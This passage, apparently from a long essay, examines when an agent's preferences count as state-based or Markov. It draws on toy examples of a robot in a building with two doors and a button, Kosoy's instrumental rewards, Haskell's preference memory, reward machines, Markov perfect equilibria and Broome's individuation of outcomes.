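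These results are good evidence that leaving reward out of the state can ruin a plan, but they don't show that the state of the corridor depends on what the robot wants. The robot either has a load or it doesn't, and the predictive state misses this only because the robot has no sensor for it. A scale in the floor would make the load part of the observation-only state, whatever the robot's goal. In the plain building, a new sensor would have nothing to detect, because the door leaves no trace in the room.

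### Rewards that an experiment would reveal

People often care about things they don't see. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. She usually can't see the result when it happens, if ever, but she or somebody else could check it. Kosoy distinguishes such a reward, which is only imperceptible at the moment, from one that no experiment could ever reveal, such as the reward for the good and bad states above.

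Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to "instrumental states", which are predictive states under another name. Two situations are the same state if the agent could not tell them apart by any course of action. An instrumental reward function gives each state a number, which must vary continuously with the state. A mixture of two states must get the average of their numbers, weighted as in the mixture, because the agent can't distinguish the mixture from a lottery between them.

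Kosoy proves that instrumental reward functions are exactly the ones an agent could measure by experiment. For each function, there is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and a payoff based on what the agent has seen by then, whose average equals the reward of the state where the experiment began. Conversely, every such experiment with bounded payoffs defines an instrumental reward function.

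Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and works on scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal, but also sets off machinery that ruins the metal's shape. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed nearly all the time and hardly ever sees what it is working for. Yet "open the shutter, then see a paperclip" is a test, so the predictive state already includes what matters, and we don't have to add the reward to the observations.

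In the plain building, no experiment that starts in the room can reveal the door, so no instrumental reward function represents MATCH. In the building with the scoreboard, an instrumental reward function that gives reward for a 1 on the board represents it.

Kosoy also defines "semi-instrumental" rewards, which may depend on the history as well as the state. MATCH has a reward of this kind in either building, but the category also includes Shah's construction, which makes any policy optimal. Kosoy thinks instrumental rewards, which depend only on the state of the environment, are arguably the better model of goal-directed behaviour.

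The averaging condition also makes instrumental rewards narrower than Markov rewards on the same states. An example is the coin that lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails so far. A reward of 1 when d is even and 0 when it is odd depends only on the predictive state. The probability that it is the 0.6 coin is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.6 at d = 1 and about 0.69 at d = 2. An instrumental reward must be linear in that probability, so it can't go from 1 to 0 and back to 1 as the probability rises.

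Defining states by observation causes a problem when the agent might not survive. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that could save its client by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot's observations are the same blank forever after its death, every way of dying leads to the same state and reward, whether or not the client lived. Kosoy concludes that this seems incompatible with self-sacrifice that depends on what happens in the world afterwards. We could have many "dead" states that look the same and differ in reward, but then the reward is unobservable again, and we lose any guarantee that the agent can learn.

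### Whether the agent's inputs settle the states

We could also use the agent's design to determine what the states are. This proposal comes from a dispute about theorems on how optimal agents tend to behave. According to the theorems, if the agent hardly discounts the future, then in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying, because staying alive keeps more outcomes available.

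Critics objected that the number of outcomes is up to the modeller. If we count death as a million different states that look alike, most reward functions will favour dying. Or if a student records everything she does in a blog that nobody reads, and the blog is part of the state, no two courses of action lead to the same state. If the same number of actions is also available everywhere, every state offers equally many possibilities.

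The reply to the critics was that an agent's designer has already fixed the states. The agent's policy takes inputs and produces outputs in definite forms, such as camera images and numbers from 1 to 10. If the next input depends only on the current input and output, these encodings and the way the world works determine an MDP without rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, the inputs might be the game's screens. Whether losing to the red ghost is one state or an enormous number of states then depends on the screens, and the claim that it is an enormous number is false. By the same reasoning, the unread blog counts as part of the state only if the agent's input includes it.

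This works for the building. If the agent's input is only its current camera image, there is one room and MATCH is not Markov. If the input also includes the agent's last action, there are two rooms and MATCH is Markov. We can tell which case holds by inspecting the agent, without considering what it wants.

The critics replied that the choice of encoding is subjective, since somebody could build a Pac-Man agent whose only inputs are "start", "caught" and "safe". The other side conceded that no encoding is uniquely correct, and claimed only that the choice of agent determines the encoding. That is enough to make a claim about a particular agent true or false, but why the agent has those inputs still matters.

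Hutter calls finding the right state representation "an art performed by human designers", and the designers usually know the task. Someone who wants an agent to succeed at MATCH will include its last action in the input, because the agent can't succeed without it. According to the file that defines the corridor problem, one bit of memory, recording whether the agent has a load, is enough to act optimally, and a designer would add that bit because of the reward.

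Learned encodings can depend on the reward even more directly. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes representations that predict the correct expected rewards for any sequence of actions, so they have to encode the reward function as well as the transitions. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) adds that such a representation always encodes something about the task the agent learned it on. If that information is irrelevant to a later task, the agent has to learn a new representation from its original input.

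When a designer chose the inputs to suit MATCH, MATCH is Markov relative to them, but this mostly shows that the designer chose them well. A different preference is a better test. Suppose the same agent, which sees its surroundings and its last action, visits the building every day and wants to alternate between the doors. When it stands outside, its last action was pressing or waiting, so its input doesn't show which door it used yesterday, and the preference is not Markov relative to that input.

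For some inputs, such tests can't rule anything out. One participant in the dispute imagined a sales chatbot whose input is the whole conversation so far. Each different conversation is a different input, so any preference about how the conversation goes is Markov relative to the chatbot's inputs, provided it has a utility function. Inspecting the chatbot does settle what its states are, but calling its preferences state-based doesn't rule out any of these preferences.

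### Records that the agent can change

A record such as the unread blog can turn a preference about the past into one about the present. If an author enters every event in a logbook as it happens, any preference about the events corresponds to a preference about the book's final contents. But the two preferences lead to the same behaviour only if the agent can't tamper with the book.

Suppose the room has a visitors' book with an entry naming the door the agent used, and this entry is the only trace of the door. Before it presses or waits, the agent can leave the entry alone or change it. After "left, leave it" and "right, change it", the book reads "left" in both cases. The agent's future observations have the same probabilities after both histories, so they share a state. An agent with MATCH wants to press after one and wait after the other, so MATCH is not Markov. If the ink is permanent,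 the entry is always correct, so histories with different doors never share a state and MATCH is Markov.

Compare this with an agent that wants its action to match the book. Its preference is Markov in either case. Say that pressing costs 0.3 because the button is stiff, changing the entry costs 0.1, and both agents came in by the left door:

| Plan | Value for an agent that wants to match the door | Value for an agent that wants to match the book |
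| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the entry, press | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leave the entry, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Change the entry, press | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Change the entry, wait | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The agent that cares about the door presses the button, and the agent that cares about the book alters the entry and waits. If changing the entry carried a penalty of 0.5, both agents would press the button, and we couldn't tell them apart by their behavior.

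A commenter on *a simple toy coherence theorem* gives a larger-scale example. Someone who cares only about what a history ledger contains on 1 January 2050 can do anything they like for 25 years, then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody can breach the ledger, the commenter would call this a preference about trajectories, implemented through the ledger, rather than a preference about the distant future. By our definition, the preference is still Markov, because the ledger distinguishes the histories. But the commenter's usage is better for predicting behaviour, since people who hear that an agent cares only about the final state will expect it to take any route there, including tampering.

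One reply to this kind of example is that the world is full of records, and nobody could secretly alter all of them consistently. If so, different histories rarely lead to the same state, which was Ngo's objection to snapshots. The commenter answers that there are many ways to reach the same end, as far as anyone can measure. A preference never to use one's little finger might correspond to some preference about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050, but the commenter considers this an irrelevant technicality. Defining states only by observations supports the commenter's view, because a trace then counts only if the agent could carry out a test that detects it.

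But they don't require the trace to be reliable. Suppose a porter remembers which door the agent used with probability 0.51 of being right. The test "ask the porter, then hear 'left'" has probability 0.51 after "left, leave it" and 0.49 after "right, change it". These are therefore two states again, and MATCH is Markov even though the agent can change the book. Merging states whose predictions are nearly equal would give one room, but we would have to decide how nearly equal they must be.

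## Definitions that refer to preferences and still exclude something

A porter's faint memory of the door splits the room into two states for every agent, including one that will never ask him. We could avoid such splits by letting preferences decide which differences matter, but if the whole state comes from the preference, the claim that an agent has preferences over states is empty. If we fix a state first and let the preference only add to it, we can ask how much it adds, which may be nothing.

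### What a preference adds to a fixed state

Haskell works this out for a person who chooses how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods and who, as before, ranks pairs (h, f) of a history and a plan for the rest. The physical state, for instance whether the economy is booming or crashing, changes by chance and never depends on what the person consumes. Two histories of the same length, h and h′, share a block if three conditions hold:

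1. They end in the same physical state.
2. For every plan f, the person is indifferent between (h, f) and (h′, f).
3. If the person then consumes the same amount after both, and the same physical state follows, the two longer histories also share a block.

The third condition refers to later blocks, so we have to work backwards. Complete histories share a block if they have the same final utility. We then use those blocks to group the histories that are one period shorter, and so on. Each earlier block contains a single physical state, and its preference memory is whatever distinguishes it from other blocks with the same physical state.

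Haskell proves that no adequate summary of the past can be coarser than the blocks in Haskell's definition. Suppose another summary includes the physical state, determines the utility of every plan, and can be updated from the last summary, the consumption and the new physical state. If h and h′ have the same summary, they meet the first two conditions for sharing a block. After the same consumption and the same next physical state, their summaries are again the same, so the argument repeats until the last period, where equal summaries mean equal final utilities. So h and h′ share a block, and the other summary is at least as fine.

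We call a preference state-based if its memory is trivial, meaning that every period before the end has one block for each physical state. A preference can fail this condition because we chose the physical states without looking at the preference.

To apply this to the building, we use actions in place of consumption and take "outside" and "room" as the physical states. Suppose that, both outside and in the room, the agent ranks whole trajectories by the utilities in the first section. Under PRESS, "left, then press" and "right, then press" are equally good, and so are the two trajectories that end in waiting, so the room is one state. Under MATCH, "left, then press" is better than "right, then press", so the room is two states. It is also two states under DOOR, because any trajectory through the left door is better than the same one through the right.

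DOOR has a Markov reward with only one room, so Haskell's conditions can require memory that a Markov reward does not. A weaker test is whether the agent ranks the plans in the same order after both histories. The next table shows whether one room is enough under each test, and includes the agent from an earlier section that cares half as much about pressing after the right door.

| Test | PRESS | DOOR | Pressing matters half as much after the right door | MATCH |
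| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent between the two histories under every plan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Some Markov reward represents the preference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same ranking of plans after both histories | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Passing a test in this table implies passing the ones below it. If the past never changes the utility of a trajectory, swapping what follows two histories leaves the sum of their utilities unchanged, which is what a Markov reward requires. If there is a Markov reward, the past adds the same constant to the value of every plan, so the order of the plans stays the same. The weakest test is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness.

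The result for DOOR also depends on what the agent ranks once it is in the room. Haskell gives the person a separate ranking for each period, so we could suppose that an agent that preferred the left door when it was outside no longer cares which door it used, which makes its memory trivial. Deciding whether it still cares is the same as deciding between giving DOOR's reward at the door and giving it at the end, and the agent's choices in the room can't settle the question. The weaker test avoids the problem by comparing only plans that the agent could still choose between.

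In one of Haskell's examples, a person is used to a level of consumption z. After the person consumes c, this habit becomes αz + (1 − α)c, and each period's utility depends on c − z. The preference memory is a single number, however long the history is. With α = ½ and a starting habit of 0, consuming 2 and then 1 leaves a habit of 1, and so does consuming 0 and then 2, so these two histories are in the same block.

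If the utility of a period is c − z, a higher habit lowers the value of every plan by the same amount, so it doesn't change the person's choices. The weaker test therefore drops the habit, but Haskell's conditions still keep it as memory because the person would rather have a low habit than a high one. If each extra unit of consumption above the habit adds less utility than the last, the habit generally affects the ranking of plans, and both tests keep it.

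### What the construction assumes

Haskell's theorem is that one can evaluate plans step by step using only the blocks, given six axioms and a technical condition on how the person values risky futures. One axiom, dynamic consistency, applies to two plans with the same consumption today. If the person will find the first plan at least as good as the second tomorrow, whatever physical state comes up, the person must also find it at least as good today.

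The agent from an earlier section that chooses between work and play, and recalculates its plan at every step, breaks this axiom. At the start, it prefers playing once to playing twice, but after playing once it prefers to play again. So the theorem excludes some agents even before we measure the memory.

PRESS also breaks the axiom that more consumption today is strictly better when everything later is equally good. In the building, this axiom would require one of the doors to be better in itself, but an agent with PRESS doesn't care which door it uses. We can still compute the blocks, because the grouping and the argument that it is the coarsest use only comparisons between histories.

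The axioms do not include independence, so a preference can have trivial memory without having a utility over trajectories. An example is the Epstein–Zin preference, which economists use to separate a person's attitude to risk from their attitude to delay. Let the value of a period be

[½ √c + ½ √v]²

where c is consumption and v is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the risky future. To find v, we average the fourth roots of the possible future values and raise the result to the fourth power. Suppose consumption is 1 in the next period, and 1 or 0 in the last period, depending on a fair coin. If the coin lands only at the last period, the whole prospect is worth 0.39. If it lands one period earlier, the prospect is worth 0.53. The person wants to know sooner, although both plans give the same streams of consumption with the same probabilities.

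No reward for consumption, added up over time, can represent this preference, because both plans would get the same total. Yet the value of a plan depends only on the current physical state and the plan, so "state-based" in Haskell's sense covers some preferences that no ordinary reward function can represent.

In the other direction, some agents have a memory only because they learn. Suppose the physical state is the side that came up last in the example of the two coins from the section on predicted observations, where one lands heads with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A person who wants only to win bets has to remember how many more heads than tails there have been. Haskell counts beliefs based on such a count as preference memory, so this person's preference is not state-based. Predictive states already include the count, so the memory is trivial if we start from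 them. A person who becomes gloomy after a crash, even though the true probabilities haven't changed, would still need memory.

Under further conditions, Haskell divides the memory into beliefs, which affect how the person evaluates risk, and tastes, which affect current utility and patience. We could then call a preference state-based if the taste part is trivial. But the division depends partly on the modeller's choices, and we can't always determine it from behaviour. In one of Haskell's examples, an anxious person gives disaster a higher probability after bad periods and also suffers from the anxiety itself. Either could lead to a cautious choice.

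### Memory written as a formula or a machine

Haskell starts from a ranking and derives the memory, whereas Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, start from a written description of what the agent should have done. In their example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it first. They write such rewards in a logic with "and", "or" and "not", plus the past operators "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some time so far), "always" (at every time so far) and "since". The agent receives the reward in every state where the formula is true.

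Their algorithm works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now, and repeats this until it needs nothing new. It then attaches the relevant facts to each state as labels. Suppose the reward requires Q to be true now and P to have been true two steps ago. P and Q are each true or false, so there are four original states. Where Q is false there is no reward now, but the agent must remember whether P was true one step ago, because that affects the next reward, so there are two possible labels. Where Q is true, the agent must also remember whether P was true two steps ago, so there are four. The expanded problem has 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 states.

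These formulas refer to past states, not past actions, so in the plain building they can't refer to the door. If each door opens onto its own corridor, we can write MATCH as two formulas, each with a reward of 1: "the button is in, and the agent was once in the left corridor" and "the button is out, and the agent was once in the right corridor". The algorithm then gives the room two labels. PRESS needs only "the button is in", which has no past operator, so the room gets one label. For DOOR, the room gets one label if the reward comes in the corridor and two if it comes at the end.

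If the formulas have total length L, each original state needs at most 2^L labels. Bacchus and colleagues point out that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. If the agent is rewarded at each step when P was true exactly ten steps earlier, it has to remember ten yes-or-no facts, which takes 1,024 labels. But if the reward requires only that P was true at least once in the last ten steps, the agent can remember how long ago P was last true, and eleven labels are enough. Similar-looking formulas can therefore differ greatly in how far they depart from a state-based reward.

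Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, replace the formula with a finite automaton. The automaton moves between states as events occur, and its current state determines which reward function applies. The environment's state and the machine's state together form the state of an MDP. For MATCH, the machine moves to one state after the left door and to another after the right. Reward machines can also do some things that the formulas can't. For example, a machine with two states can reward the agent whenever it has pressed a button an even number of times.

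### Whether "finite memory" says anything

The claim that an agent's preferences need only a finite memory is weaker than the claim that they are state-based. It excludes nothing when runs have a fixed length and there are finitely many actions and observations, because there are only finitely many histories to remember. MATCH, PRESS and the preference for a sequence of doors that reads the same backwards all satisfy it.

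For endless runs, the claim excludes some preferences, such as that of the agent that presses at prime-numbered steps in an unchanging room. We assume that the agent is never indifferent, so its choices reveal its preference. A machine with finitely many states that always receives the same input must eventually repeat itself, but the primes never settle into a repeating pattern. We could never refute the claim by watching the agent, though, because any finite record of its choices fits some machine with enough states.

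The claim that the agent needs at most k memory states is different, because a finite record can refute it. Starting from step 1, the agent waits, presses, presses, waits, presses, waits, presses, waits, waits. With k states, its behaviour must begin to repeat, and the steps before the repetition plus the length of one cycle can't exceed k. Checking each possibility gives:

| Largest number of memory states claimed | Step at which the record refutes it |
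| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 |

Saying that a preference needs only a small memory is useful if we give the size, but saying what the memory records is a stronger claim. "MATCH needs one bit" leaves open what the bit records. If we add that it records which door the agent used, we also learn that repainting the room will not change what the agent wants.

The size of the memory can measure how far a preference is from being state-based only if we fix the physical states first. Otherwise, anyone can reduce that size to zero by counting the memory as part of the physical state.

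### Restricting what players do instead of what they want

Economists who study games often derive the state from the players' payoffs. They avoid circularity because they restrict strategies, not preferences. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) consider games in which players act in successive periods and see everything that has happened. They call a grouping of histories consistent if, after any two histories in the same group, the same actions are available and each player ranks their own continuation strategies in the same way, provided that the other players' strategies ignore differences within groups.

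Maskin and Tirole prove that there is exactly one coarsest consistent grouping. Given two consistent groupings, we can merge any histories connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair shares a block in one grouping or the other. If the other players ignore differences within the merged blocks, they also ignore differences within the original ones, so a player's ranking stays the same along the whole chain. The merged grouping is therefore consistent too, and two different groupings can't both be the coarsest possible. Maskin and Tirole call the block that contains a history its payoff-relevant history. A Markov strategy does the same thing after every history in a block, and a Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of such strategies in which each player does best against the others after every history.

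With a single player, their condition is the weaker test from the table above, so the room counts as one state for DOOR and two for MATCH. Saying that this player's ranking of plans depends only on the payoff-relevant state adds nothing, since we defined the state that way. But the player's actions can still depend on something else. For example, an agent with DOOR that presses after the left door and waits after the right is behaving optimally, but its strategy is not Markov.

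A lone agent can do as well with a Markov strategy as with any other, because what is best after one history in a block is also best after the others. With several players, restricting them to Markov strategies can change the outcome. Suppose two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round of an infinitely repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

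Past payoffs add a constant to each player's total and don't affect the rest of the game, so all histories of the same length share a block. A Markov strategy can therefore depend on the date but not on what anyone did. Since the other player can't respond later, defecting now always gives a player 1 more than cooperating. Both players therefore always defect, and each gets a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

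Without the restriction, both players could cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever. Cooperating gives each player 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while defecting gives 3 now and 1 in every later period, a total of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but it depends on the players remembering a defection that doesn't change the payoffs available later. The Markov restriction excludes it, on the principle that "bygones are bygones". The claim that real players use Markov strategies would be false if we saw them cooperate for years and stop after one of them defected.

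Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, give a reason for imposing the restriction in some games. Their example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each period. If the competitor enters, the store either accommodates or fights it. Compared with accommodating, no entry is worth 1 more to the store and fighting is worth c less. Each competitor sees only what happened in the previous period.

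In some equilibria, past accommodation encourages entry. Suppose c = ½ and the store's discount factor is 0.9. The store fights half the time, which makes each competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. Competitors enter with probability 0.37 if the store accommodated in the previous period, and otherwise stay out. The store is indifferent between fighting and accommodating, because accommodating saves ½ now but makes the next entry more likely, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.37 × 1.5 ≈ ½. Competitors' entry depends on what the store did last period, even though they expect the same response from it whatever happened before.

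Bhaskar and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears if each player sometimes has a tiny private reason to prefer one action, because hardly any player is then exactly indifferent. The next competitor sees only the current outcome, so earlier events don't affect what the store gains by fighting, and the store ignores them. A competitor therefore learns nothing useful from the previous outcome and ignores it too. Every competitor enters and the store always accommodates, which is the Markov equilibrium. They prove a general result of this kind for games in which only one player moves at a time, and all players but one live for a limited time and can't see far into the past. The result does not apply to the game of cooperation, where both players move at once.

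A small change in payoffs can also make the Markov restriction empty. Suppose that once anyone has defected, mutual cooperation is worth 1.999 instead of 2. Histories with and without a defection now differ in their payoffs, so they belong to different blocks, and the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects is Markov. Maskin and Tirole recognise this problem and consider only those equilibria of the altered game that lie close to Markov equilibria of the original, since minor causes should have minor effects. They prove that such equilibria exist for nearly all games. We must still know the payoffs before we see the behaviour, because an analyst who is free to add a slight resentment to the payoffs can make any punishment look payoff-relevant.

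### How finely to describe an outcome

Philosophers face a similar problem with the outcomes in expected utility theory. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), discusses Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to be circular and so to violate transitivity.

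Maurice can answer that staying at home is merely restful when he could have gone to Rome, but cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. If these are different outcomes, there is no circle. But anybody could defend any choices this way. Three options make three pairs, and if we describe each option by what the person turned down for it, we get six outcomes. Each outcome appears in only one choice, so no sequence of choices can form a circle. Transitivity then excludes nothing, just as a preference over states excludes nothing when each history has its own state.

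Broome treats two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, they are different outcomes and his preferences are transitive. If it isn't, rationality requires him to be indifferent between them, so they are the same outcome and his preferences are intransitive. The rule refers to preferences that would be rational for anyone, whether or not Maurice has them.

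Broome's rule also limits when we can give a utility function to an agent whose preferences violate independence. The agent that would rather flip a coin than press or wait for sure had a utility function once we distinguished "flipped, then pressed" from "pressed". The rule allows that distinction only if there is a reason to care about the flip. A parent deciding which of two children gets the only sweet has such a reason, because a coin flip is fair to both. It is hard to think of a reason when the choice is about a button and nobody else is involved.

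A follower of Hume will object that reason can't tell us what to want. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. On this view, no preference between two distinguishable outcomes is irrational in itself, so rationality never requires indifference and Broome's rule permits every split. Many people who hold this view also think rationality requires consistent preferences. Broome replies that they can't have both, because if every split is permissible, any choices count as consistent and the requirement has no content.

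The reply works against someone who wants transitivity alone to exclude something. It shows that transitivity needs some limit on how finely we describe outcomes, but not that there are rational requirements of indifference. A Humean could set that limit without such requirements, for instance by fixing the descriptions before seeing the choices. Asking Maurice whether he cares about cowardice would also help, but no choice could confirm his answer. He can't choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains, because the alternatives on offer determine which one he gets. The agent in the room has the same difficulty with the door it came through.

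Under a matching rule for states, two histories lead to different states if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to want different things afterwards. Suppose that at the left door the agent promises somebody to press the button, and at the right door it promises somebody to wait. Its promise gives it a reason to act differently in the room depending on which door it used, so the room counts as two states and MATCH is state-based. If the doors differ only in which side of the wall they are on, the agent has no such reason, so the room counts as one state and MATCH is not state-based.

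The number of rooms is the same for all three preferences in each case. Even an agent with PRESS, who doesn't care about promises, has two rooms after making them. So a preference can fail to be state-based even though the definition of state refers to what it is rational to want. But for a Humean who accepts no rational limits on wants, the rule makes every history a separate state, and every preference with a utility function is state-based again.

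This rule and the observation-only definition can give different results. A promise may leave no trace that the agent could ever observe, in which case there is one room under the observation-only definition and two under the matching rule. The observation-only definition also treats rooms as different if they differ only in a wallpaper pattern that the agent will see again, though the pattern is hardly a reason to press a button. The matching rule fits our ordinary judgements better in both cases. But people who disagree about whether a promise made to a stranger is a reason to press a button will also disagree about how many rooms there are, and no observation of the agent or the building would settle it.
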